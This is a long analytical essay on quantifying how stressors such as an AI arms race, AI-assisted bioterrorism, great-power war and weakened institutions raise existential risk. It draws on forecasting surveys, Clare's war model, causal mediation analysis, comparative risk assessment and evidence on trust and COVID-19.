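The overall medians imply that AI would more than double the success rate, but in the trial it made no detectable difference. The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, but they also expected a doubling. The result is weak evidence about the danger today, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and AI has become much more capable since. It is better evidence about the accuracy of forecasters, who misjudged AI's effect on a concrete task that was already under way. They had far more information than anyone has when estimating how an arms race affects human survival.

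When the forecasters learned the results, their median forecast for a major outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put it at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently saw technical skill as only one of several obstacles, since they expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to little more than double the risk. They also disagreed widely, with the middle half of first-round forecasts running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

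### Building the estimate from parts

Asking for only the final probability hides the reasoning behind it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the problem into steps and estimates each one. The model covers only individuals and very small groups. It starts with the number of people who have some relevant education and enough money, then multiplies by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic.

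With present barriers, this gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another tenth of science graduates to make a virus and also helped people plan attacks. The yearly chance rose to about 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. The risk ratio is about 7 and the attributable fraction is about 86%, near the experts' 80%.

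Breaking the estimate into steps shows why the risk grows by less than the number of capable people, which rises elevenfold. In Righetti's central figures, most of the present risk comes from a small group of trained specialists, and AI only doubles their ability. The steps also show which assumptions matter most. Righetti assumed that non-specialists would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the central figures give a risk about 40% lower in the scenario with AI. The assumption is a plausible guess about motives that no laboratory test could confirm.

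Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and figures, which may have influenced their own. Righetti had also worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's study and used its survey for several inputs, so the similarity between 80% and 86% is not independent confirmation.

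The reviewers also became less certain with each step. Their range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of people who could make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the expected deaths, which are still several steps short of existential catastrophe.

### From an epidemic to an existential catastrophe

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million deaths, fewer than COVID-19 caused. Turning the experts' forecasts into a contribution to existential risk requires estimating the chance that such an epidemic would kill a large part of humanity and the chance that humanity would then never recover.

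The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides some figures for the last step. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast dangers to humanity and try to change each other's minds. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the median forecasts for engineered pathogens by 2100:

| | Kills at least 10% of humanity | Human extinction |
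|---|---|---|
| Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Dividing the second column by the first suggests that the experts thought one in three of these disasters would end in extinction, while the superforecasters thought one in 80 would. These figures are rough because they are again ratios of medians, and only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey.

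Suppose that AI raises the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% for a century, which adds 1.2 epidemics on average. Suppose also, for illustration, that one in 200 of them kills a tenth of humanity. If the chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction is one in three, as the experts estimated, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If it is one in 80, as the superforecasters estimated, AI adds 0.0075 percentage points. The two results differ by a factor of 27, even though they use the same epidemic forecasts.

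The risk ratio of 5 may not hold for extinction either. It would hold only if the additional epidemics were as dangerous as the ones that would have happened anyway. If most of them came from amateurs copying known viruses, perhaps one in 1,000 would kill a tenth of humanity, compared with one in 200 of the others. The ratio for these larger disasters would then be 1.8, and AI's share of the risk would fall from 80% to 44%. The ratio could also be higher than 5, since AI might help someone design a pathogen worse than any known one. Righetti's scenario for such a pathogen raises the central estimate to 10 million deaths and the upper end to 100 million, which is still only a little over 1% of humanity.

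### How much the experts disagree about the total

A stressor's contribution in percentage points also depends on total existential risk, and people who have studied that risk disagree widely about its size. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

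Individual answers varied far more. A commenter on the online post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The post reports a February 2026 survey of 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That outcome is broader than extinction, and people who think the danger is small have little reason to attend such a summit, so the figure doesn't show that expert opinion as a whole has moved since 2022.

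The two groups still disagreed after debate. The biological risk experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was then about 10%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. The organizers asked about larger disasters and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament, because they feared that discussing these questions would spread dangerous ideas. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Neither group is obviously more trustworthy. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about the near future, and the organizers had recruited some of the experts because they already worked on existential risk.

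If a stressor increases the danger from engineered pandemics by a tenth, it adds 0.33 percentage points to existential risk on Ord's figures. On the tournament's figures, it adds 0.1 points to the risk of extinction if the experts are right, but only 0.001 points if the superforecasters are. Someone choosing between preventing arms races and improving schools needs to know which of these estimates is closest to the truth, but someone ranking stressors that all work through pandemics does not, because a different total risk would change each stressor's contribution by the same proportion.

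Newer surveys can supply other pieces of the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is part of a series that surveys the same panel over time. In it, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. Subtracting the second from the first would overstate AI's indirect contribution, because the remainder would include catastrophes from wars and pandemics that AI had nothing to do with. Isolating the indirect part also requires forecasting the chance of such a catastrophe if AI did not worsen the stressor. The survey also asked about democratic decline in the ten largest economies, a form of weakened institutions. Forecasts of the chance of catastrophe with and without that decline would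 give the two probabilities for this stressor.

### Choosing a method

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of the probability of existential hazards and informally graded the methods behind them. The examples in this table are approximate matches, which Beard and colleagues did not grade themselves:

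| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Ord | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple model | Righetti | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Williams and colleagues | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Righetti's reviewers | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
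| Bayesian network | None here | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | Stott and colleagues | High | High | Very low | High |

A grade describes how a method usually performs, and a particular study can do better. Righetti, for instance, gave ranges for every input, which many simple models lack. But the low grade for simple models is justified. Beard and colleagues found that two sets of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the danger of the same influenza experiments, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they had chosen different inputs.

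The highest-graded method, adapting a large scientific model, requires a model that already works, and none exists for international rivalry or public trust. A Bayesian network suits the study of stressors better. It is a diagram of causes and effects, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's, with a probability for each condition given every combination of its direct causes. It can represent causes that depend on each other, and anyone who disputes a probability can change it and recalculate the result. With so little evidence, though, most of the probabilities would have to come from expert judgement, which the network would organize but not replace.

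The quality of the questioning matters when experts make forecasts. Beard and colleagues favour methods in which experts make estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. They describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Many said it was impossible. Manheim asked them to explain why, and then to imagine what properties such a disease would need. All but one dropped the claim that it was impossible. The one who didn't could now give a reason, which was that public health measures would always contain the disease in time. Experts on international relations might just as quickly dismiss the idea that an arms race could end in extinction, and similar questions could show whether they have a reason.

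Paying people for accuracy is less promising. Prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, do well on questions that resolve soon, but they can't reward a correct bet on human extinction because no one would be alive to collect. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters become considerably less accurate on questions more than a year ahead. Both could still help with nearer events, such as whether two states will sign an agreement on military AI by a certain date.

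For an AI arms race, a panel could estimate the chance of a race, existential risk with one, existential risk without one, and total existential risk. The first three determine the total, so asking for it separately checks whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. With the earlier figures of 50%, 17% and 15%, the total has to be 16%, and a forecaster who says 25% should revise at least one of the four numbers. The panel should also estimate existential risk if a specified treaty ended the race, because the estimate without a race describes a world that was probably calmer to begin with.

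## Separating the routes from stressor to catastrophe

A panel might agree that a great-power war would add two percentage points to existential risk without agreeing on how it would do so. Some members may expect the war to lead to the use of new weapons, while others fear that the winner would rule the world forever. The difference matters to a government that can't prevent the war but could still help to ban a weapon or restrain a victor.

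Epidemiologists use causal mediation analysis to divide an effect among its routes. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes a trial in which people who received cognitive behavioural therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later than people who did not. The therapy group was also more likely to be taking antidepressants. If the therapy had worked only by leading people to take the drugs, encouraging them to take the drugs without the therapy would have been cheaper.

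### Total, direct and indirect effects

In that trial, the therapy is the exposure and the use of antidepressants is a possible mediator. For a great-power war, the mediator might be the deployment of a new kind of weapon. Let M(1) be whether anyone would deploy the weapon if there were a war, and M(0) whether anyone would deploy it if there were not. Let Y(a, m) be whether an existential catastrophe would happen, where a is 1 with a war and 0 without one, and m is 1 with a deployment and 0 without one. If P is the probability across all possible futures, the three main effects are:

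total effect = P[Y(1, M(1))] − P[Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = P[Y(1, M(0))] − P[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = P[Y(1, M(1))] − P[Y(1, M(0))]

The total effect is the risk difference between a world with a war and one without. The natural direct effect is how much a war would raise the risk if it had no influence on whether anyone deployed the weapon. The natural indirect effect is how much of the risk in a war comes from the war's influence on deployment. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because P[Y(1, M(0))] cancels.

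That cancelled term causes most of the difficulty. It describes a future with a war in which people deploy the weapon only if they would also have deployed it in peace. As Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, point out, a trial lets researchers observe both of the conditions that define a total effect, but one of the conditions that define a direct effect never occurs. Researchers have to construct it from pieces of the two worlds they can observe:

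P[Y(1, M(0))] = sum over m of P(catastrophe | war, m) × P(m | no war)

They combine the chance of a deployment in the world at peace with the danger of a deployment in the world at war.

### Clare's model of great-power war

Tse's *Risks from great power conflicts* (2018) compared great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills people in many ways. In 2022, Stephen Clare, who posts as poppinfresh, tried to put numbers on the routes from great-power rivalry to existential catastrophe. After speaking to about 20 experts, Clare sorted the routes into three groups: tension that may never become a war, the war itself, and its aftermath. The 35% chance of war used earlier to interpret Ord's estimate came from the same work.

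Tension could make states less willing to cooperate and quicker to build dangerous weapons. In a war, they might use nuclear weapons or something worse. Afterwards, the winner might impose a permanent dictatorship, or another disaster might strike while the survivors were still weak.

Clare considered most of these routes very unlikely to end in existential catastrophe. Clare gave a large nuclear exchange perhaps a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, which humanity might still survive. If a war happened, Clare estimated a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world and a 1% chance that its rule would then be permanent. The chance of both was therefore one in 10,000, and Clare thought a fatal second disaster was about as unlikely.

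More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. Clare could not say what they would be, any more than a researcher in the early 1930s could have described the atomic bomb, but thought it more likely than not that states would develop some by 2100. These are Clare's ranges for what might follow:

| | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone deploys the weapons, if they exist | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
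| Chance that a deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

The weapons could be deployed deliberately or by accident. Clare expected deployment to be more dangerous during a war because states would probably deploy them more widely.

The total risk by 2100 came to between 1% and 2%. Clare later estimated, in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a 0.05% to 2% chance that war would directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) also describes a rough estimate that started from how often wars have broken out in the past and arrived at a chance of just under 1% for an extinction-level war this century.

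### Splitting the effect of war

The ranges are wide, but their midpoints are enough to show how mediation analysis works. The example below also assumes a 50% chance that the weapons will exist, whether or not there is a war. It is an illustration, not one of Clare's published results.

risk without a war = 50% × 17.5% × 7.55% = 0.66%

risk with a war = 50% × 50% × 12.75% = 3.19%

The total effect is 2.5 percentage points, and the risk ratio for catastrophes caused by new weapons is 4.8. The ratio for existential risk as a whole would be only about 1.2, because adding 2.5 points to the 15% risk that Ord's figures imply without a war gives 17.5%.

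With a 35% chance of war, the average risk from new weapons is 1.5%. Preventing the war would reduce it to 0.66%, so the attributable fraction is 57%. Using the midpoints, war itself accounts for 0.88 percentage points, about half of the 1.7 points in Ord's estimate of a tenth. Clare described the whole 1% to 2% as the risk "due to" great-power war and noted that it fitted well with Ord's estimate, but one of the model's two chains of events assumes no war, and people might deploy some of the weapons even without one.

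War raises the risk in two ways, by making deployment more likely and by making each deployment more dangerous. The next table combines them. The top left cell is a world at peace, the bottom right cell is a world at war, and the other two are mixtures that never occur:

| | Deployment as dangerous as in peace | Deployment as dangerous as in war |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment as likely as in peace | 0.66% | 1.12% |
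| Deployment as likely as in war | 1.89% | 3.19% |

War would add 0.46 points (18% of the total effect) if it only made deployments more dangerous, and 1.23 points (49%) if it only made them more likely. The remaining 0.84 points (33%) arise only because war does both, and this excess of the joint effect over the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction.

The share of the effect that runs through deployment is therefore 49% or 82%, depending on whether the interaction is included. Gan's division of the danger of an AI race was ambiguous for the same reason. The natural indirect effect, as defined above, includes the interaction, so its share is 82%. This much of the extra risk would disappear if wartime deployments became as rare as peacetime ones.

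Even the "direct" 18% depends on deployment, because it comes from deployments that would have happened in peace too but that the war makes more dangerous. VanderWeele describes a finer division of the effect into four parts, due to mediation alone, interaction alone, both, or neither. The part due to neither is zero here, because a weapon that nobody deploys can't cause a catastrophe in the model. Preventing every deployment would therefore remove 100% of the war's effect, which means there are three correct answers to how much of the danger runs through deployment.

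The split also depends on how finely the mediator is measured. If an analyst recorded the scale of each deployment instead of only whether one happened, some of the 18% would count as indirect, since wider deployment is Clare's reason for expecting more danger in a war. The chance that the weapons exist doesn't affect the split, because if they were certain to exist, every risk in the table would double and the percentages would stay the same.

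### What has to be true for the split to be causal

A simple analysis of the therapy trial suggests that antidepressants make depression worse. The likely explanation is that people who took them were often in more difficult circumstances, such as having lost someone close to them. Researchers had assigned the therapy at random, but nobody had assigned the drugs at random. A mediation analysis needs protection against confounding of the mediator as well as of the exposure, and VanderWeele lists four assumptions. Each could fail for war:

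| Assumption | Something that could break it |
|---|---|
| No unmeasured common cause of war and catastrophe | Tension, which also prevents cooperation on other dangers |
| No unmeasured common cause of deployment and catastrophe | Poor testing, which makes a weapon both easier to set off by accident and more destructive than its owners expect |
| No unmeasured common cause of war and deployment | A military build-up that makes leaders readier to fight and readier to use new weapons |
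| No common cause of deployment and catastrophe that war itself affects | A breakdown of communication between governments once fighting starts |

Estimating the total effect requires only that war and catastrophe have no unmeasured common cause, so the total is more secure than any division of it. Clare's estimates were for worlds in which a war does or does not occur, so tension could distort the comparison. Because the estimates are judgements, asking a question like Ord's, about a button that prevents the war, could avoid that distortion. A similar question about military build-ups could deal with the link between war and deployment.

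Poor testing is harder to deal with, but a forecaster could give separate estimates for well-tested and badly tested weapons. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. VanderWeele notes that it becomes less plausible as more time passes between the exposure and the mediator, because more can happen in between. A great-power war could last for years, and decades later someone might deploy a weapon developed during it.

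Medical researchers often have this problem too. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* examines whether bystander resuscitation protects the brain only by restarting the heart. Heart rhythm can affect both whether the heart restarts and how well the brain recovers, but paramedics record it after compressions have begun and may already have changed it. The paper notes that this violates the assumption. Measuring such a variable does not generally solve the problem, because the direct effect depends on the values the variable would have taken in the same patient both with and without compressions.

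### Comparing two worlds that cannot both happen

Even with no confounding in either world, the formula for P[Y(1, M(0))] also requires cross-world independence, which means that Y(1, m) must be independent of M(0). In this example, whether deploying the weapons during a war would cause a catastrophe in a given future must be unrelated to whether anyone would have deployed them in that same future had there been peace.

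*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows how this assumption can fail without any ordinary confounding. In its hypothetical example, a gene slows walking in people who haven't had a knee replacement and worsens scarring in people who have. Because each effect occurs in only one group, studying either group alone wouldn't reveal a problem, but the gene still links how fast someone would walk without surgery to how well they would feel after it.

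Something similar could happen with weapons. Suppose that, where the new weapons exist, they are volatile in half of the futures and stable in the other half:

| | Volatile weapons | Stable weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deployment in peace | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Chance of deployment in war | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a peacetime deployment is catastrophic | 7.55% | 7.55% | 7.55% |
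| Chance that a wartime deployment is catastrophic | 25% | 0.5% | 12.75% |

The averages are still the earlier midpoints, so an analyst who didn't know about the two types would see nothing unusual in either wars or peaceful centuries. But the weapons most likely to go off in peace are now the ones that would do the most harm in a war. The risk in a war with peacetime deployments is 1.88% instead of 1.12%, and the direct effect rises from 18% of the total to 48%.

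No experiment could rule this out. Andrews and Didelez explain that a test would require observing the same person under one condition, restoring everything to its earlier state, and then observing that person under the other condition. For war, the test would have to restore the world to its earlier state and repeat the same century under the other condition.

Without the cross-world assumption, we can only calculate a range for the direct effect. Among futures in which the weapons exist, someone would deploy them in peacetime in 17.5%, and a wartime deployment would be catastrophic in 12.75%. If the second group lies entirely within the first, the risk in a war with the same deployments as in peacetime is 12.75%. If the two groups don't overlap, the risk is zero. After subtracting the peacetime risk of 1.3% and halving the result, because the weapons exist in only half of all futures, the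 direct effect could be anywhere from −0.7 to +5.7 percentage points. The total effect is only 2.5 points, and the range doesn't even establish whether the direct effect is positive. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranges calculated this way always contain the true value but may be wider than necessary.

### Interventional effects

A government planning a treaty may not need to know what would have happened in each future at peace. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between explaining an effect and asking what an intervention would achieve. Interventional effects are designed for the second purpose. Imagine a war in which a lottery decides whether anyone deploys the weapons, with the odds set at the peacetime level of 17.5% wherever the weapons exist. If G(0) is the result of a lottery with peacetime odds and G(1) the result of one with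 wartime odds:

interventional direct effect = P[Y(1, G(0))] − P[Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = P[Y(1, G(1))] − P[Y(1, G(0))]

Using the midpoints, these are 0.46 and 2.07 percentage points, or 18% and 82% of the total effect. They stay the same when half of the weapons are volatile, because the lottery does not depend on which futures would have had a deployment in peace. The 82% is also the share of the effect that a treaty would remove if it made wartime deployment no more likely than peacetime deployment and worked equally well for every kind of weapon. Such a treaty would reduce the risk during a war from 3.19% to 1.12%. A treaty that worked only for stable weapons would reduce it much less.

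Interventional effects support a weaker claim, because they describe the result of an imagined policy and don't show how much of the harm in any actual war would pass through deployment. Andrews and Didelez also warn that these effects may not add up to the total effect when the exposure changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. War might do this by cutting communication between governments.

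They don't remove ordinary confounding either. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* used them to study Korean patients because cross-world independence was not credible. The survey had not recorded how severe the patients' diseases were or how intensively doctors treated them. The paper therefore says the advantage of these effects is that they still have a clear meaning when such confounders exist, but its estimates are not adjusted for them.

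Researchers could also divide the exposure itself. Breum and colleagues explain that if one component of a treatment acts only through the mediator and another acts only in other ways, researchers could in principle test each separately. Forecasters might divide war into the pressure to use every available weapon and the loss of the cooperation needed to contain the damage. They could consider a war in which the enemies kept their emergency communications and medical cooperation. The division would fail if losing those communications also made deployment more likely, which seems probable.

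### The experts' objections to Clare's model

Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They pointed out that it had no feedback, although new weapons can increase or reduce the tension that led states to build them. It also left out important actors. A smaller state might develop weapons of mass destruction, or a regional conflict might draw in the great powers, as happened in the Balkans before the First World War. And the model included little detail about how a tense world differs from a calm one.

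Clare agreed that the model was incomplete. Clare had left out the smaller actors mainly for practical reasons, but also believed that most of the risk came from the great powers' dealings with one another. The model omitted the effects of tension because Clare could not tell whether they were good or bad overall. Hostile states cooperate less, but they may also invest in defences, and if they adopt different policies, the same mistake is less likely to harm all of them.

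For anyone studying AI, the most serious omission is tension, because an AI race can do harm without a war, and so most of its effect could lie outside the model. In 2022, Clare did not think military spending on AI was large enough to count as an arms race, but considered AI's share of the risk from great-power conflict a key question.

Clare also argued that the routes differ so much in size that most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the main conclusions. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, in which new weapons come first. It is a poor defence of more detailed results:

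| | Low end of every range | Midpoints | High end of every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a war | 0.0025% | 0.66% | 2.25% |
| Risk with a war | 0.075% | 3.19% | 8.75% |
| Risk ratio | 30 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Share of new-weapons risk attributable to war | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| Share through deployment, without and with the interaction | 17% or 86% | 49% or 82% | 46% or 77% |

The choice of midpoint also affects the estimate. For a range of 0.1% to 15%, the arithmetic mean of the two ends is 7.55%, but the geometric mean is only 1.2%. Someone who thinks in factors of ten would choose the geometric mean.

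Even the ranking depends on some confident judgements. A commenter objected that Clare's evidence about recovery after a war covered only fairly direct extinction, and that a damaged civilization might handle dangerous technologies badly or fall under a permanent dictatorship. Clare acknowledged that the model rested on a hidden and questionable assumption that the most critical decisions about humanity's future would wait until civilization recovered. If a worldwide totalitarian state had a 50% chance of lasting forever, instead of 1%, dictatorship after a war would add 0.17 points and account for about a tenth of the total.

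### Pathway models of AI risk

More recent work traces similar pathways for AI, often without assigning probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws a flowchart for each of six risks, including geopolitical risk and the gradual loss of control. It separates first-order effects from second-order ones, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. Social stressors work mostly through second-order effects, which the paper says researchers often neglect. The flowcharts help identify possible points of intervention, but they can't show which intervention would reduce the risk most.

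Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every arrow in a pathway from stressor to catastrophe needs its own evidence. They also note that several essential services might fail together either because one failure causes the next or because all of them depend on the same faulty AI system. In mediation analysis, the first failure's effect on later services runs through a mediator, while the faulty system is a confounder. Repairing the first service would prevent the other failures only if its failure had been causing them.

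Other researchers do estimate probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading ways to do this, both developed mainly for cyberattacks. In one, the scenario-based model, experts estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. They then estimate how AI changes each number, using AI systems' scores on standard tests as evidence. This is close to Clare's method, but it can draw on some historical data on attacks without AI.

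The alternative is a Bayesian network, which represents the conditions behind many possible attacks, including the strength of the defences. It suits a government that wants to know whether the overall danger has passed a limit. However, the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly with the number of causes. A condition with ten direct causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so the academics' complaint about missing feedback would apply to them too. The same restriction appears in *Dark Speculation* (2025), in which analysts write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, draw each as a graph without loops, and use the stories to inform a statistical model of how often losses occur and how large they are.

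Jackson and colleagues limit their review to the misuse of AI and some forms of loss of control, so an arms race or a weakened institution would enter these models only as background. They also report that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification, though AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45, which is one reason modellers prefer to use few inputs.

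The midpoint calculation for war also assumes independence, and that assumption may be wrong. States might be most willing to use the weapons that turn out to be most dangerous. If both wartime inputs were at the high ends of their ranges in half of the futures where the weapons exist, and at the low ends in the other half, the average of each input would be unchanged, but the risk with a war would be 4.4% instead of 3.2%.

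## Adding up the effect of weakened institutions across hazards

In Clare's model, great-power war does nearly all its harm through one hazard, weapons that nobody has invented yet. Weakened institutions do harm through several hazards, with no main one, because a government that can't make decisions or carry them out is worse at handling pathogens, nuclear crises and AI. An estimate of the damage therefore has to cover every hazard. Epidemiologists have the same problem with smoking, which causes many diseases, and they handle it with a method called comparative risk assessment.

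### One outcome at a time

The idea is to estimate a risk factor's effect on each outcome separately and then add up the results. Using the earlier invented figures for smoking, imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 200 smoke:

| Disease | Cases | Cases if nobody smoked | Cases due to smoking | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 24 | 5 | 19 | 79% |
| Heart disease | 180 | 150 | 30 | 17% |
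| Both | 204 | 155 | 49 | 24% |

The combined fraction is much closer to the one for heart disease, because heart disease is so much more common.

*Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* uses the procedure already described for finding attributable fractions, but adds one step before it and one after. Researchers first choose which pairs of risk factor and disease to include. At the end, they work out how much of one risk factor's effect passes through another. For example, excess weight causes heart disease partly by raising blood pressure.

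Forouzanfar and colleagues included a pairing only if the evidence for it met set rules. That is sensible for medicine, but leaving a pairing out has the same effect on the total as assuming a risk ratio of exactly 1. A strict rule would probably exclude the pairing of weakened institutions with the danger from AI. That pairing has the least evidence and could be the largest part of the total.

Forouzanfar and colleagues also did not try to quantify distal factors, their term for the social, cultural and economic conditions far back in the chain of causes. They only looked at how exposure to other risks changed with a country's level of development, which hinted at how large these factors might be. Weak institutions are a distal factor, so applying comparative risk assessment to them goes further than Forouzanfar and colleagues were willing to go, even though they had far better data.

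### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to think about how institutions affect very different hazards. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is a product:

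p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Institutions help protect against extinction at every layer. For an engineered pathogen, they inspect laboratories, then organize quarantines and vaccines, then maintain food supplies and order among the survivors. Suppose that c is 40%, g is 20% and e is 10%, which makes the risk of extinction 0.8%. If weaker institutions make failure 20% more likely at each layer, the three probabilities become 48%, 24% and 12%, and the risk rises to 1.38%. The total increase is 73%, much larger than the 20% at each layer, because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.73).

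The increase would be smaller than 73% for some hazards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a large asteroid would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it struck, so g is already close to 100% and a worse response can hardly raise it. If failure became 20% more likely at each of the other two layers, the risk from asteroids would rise by 44%.

Weakness at one layer can also change what reaches the next, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left such interactions out of their calculation. Poor prevention may mostly let through smaller accidents that a competent health service could contain. If the additional catastrophes in the example are only half as likely as the others to become global, raising c from 40% to 48% raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 8% to 8.8%, an increase of 10% instead of 20%.

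An event can do harm indirectly by disabling a defence. In 1977, a terrorist attack at another airport diverted traffic to Tenerife, where two planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Separate routes for taxiing and taking off would normally have kept the planes apart, but the airport was too crowded to use them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think bad global governance could disable defences against many hazards at once, and that a regional war could too, by making governments less willing to cooperate.

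There is some evidence that institutions matter for resilience in particular. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which places would best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and several other disasters. Good governance, meaning more democracy and less inequality, was among the factors that came up most often, along with isolation, self-sufficiency and decentralization. The review doesn't provide a risk ratio, and it says that many of these factors conflict with one another.

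### What happened to trusting countries during COVID-19

The best evidence concerns the response layer, because COVID-19 tested nearly every government at about the same time. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Many countries had missed most of their cases, so the study used infection estimates modelled from deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys.

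The researchers first adjusted the figures for conditions that governments mostly can't control. For infections, these included the season, altitude, income and population density. For the share of infected people who died, these included age and several other influences on health. The researchers then compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. With that many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so they used a much stricter threshold for significance than usual.

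The main indices of pandemic preparedness did not predict infections or deaths among the infected, but countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government or agreed that most people can be trusted. In richer countries, where vaccines were easy to get, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates. Trust had no significant association with the share of infected people who died, which suggests that trust worked through people's behaviour rather than through better hospitals.

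Bollyky and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which was at about the 75th percentile, assuming that trust caused the whole association:

| Kind of trust | Reduction in infections worldwide | 95% range | Equivalent risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7% to 17.8% | 1.15 |
| Trust between people | 40.3% | 24.3% to 51.4% | 1.7 |

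The reductions are attributable fractions, measured against a level of trust that some countries have already reached. The last column converts each reduction into a ratio by dividing 1 by the share of infections that would remain. Adding the two reductions would be a mistake, because the researchers estimated each one separately and the two kinds of trust may overlap.

The study supports the importance of institutions less than these figures suggest. The largest association was with trust between ordinary people, which institutions only partly control. Government effectiveness, state fragility and electoral democracy, which seem much closer to institutional strength, had no significant association with infections. Corruption did, but its association was smaller than trust's. The 1.15 for trust in government is therefore the more relevant ratio here.

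### Did trust prevent the infections?

Bollyky and colleagues called their study exploratory and warned that they had not designed it to identify causes. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and testing each measure separately can't show which of them was responsible. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered during the pandemic, when a government that had handled it well might already have earned more trust. Comparing countries is also weak evidence about individuals, because trusting countries could have fewer infections even if trusting people were no safer than their neighbours.

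Other researchers have mostly found that trust in government or public institutions was associated with fewer deaths, at least early in the pandemic. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied up to 35 mainly advanced countries and argued for using trust measures from before the pandemic. By mid-November 2020, each additional percentage point in the share of people who trusted their government was associated with about 7.5 fewer deaths per million. Authoritarian governments did no better than others. Pre-pandemic trust mattered less as the pandemic went on.

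*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that states with more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year, but that excess deaths then rose more in those states than elsewhere. One possible explanation is that the states with more trust had delayed some deaths without preventing them. This would be another example of the difference between excess and etiologic cases, since in a study that ended after one year, people who died in the second or third would be counted as saved by trust.

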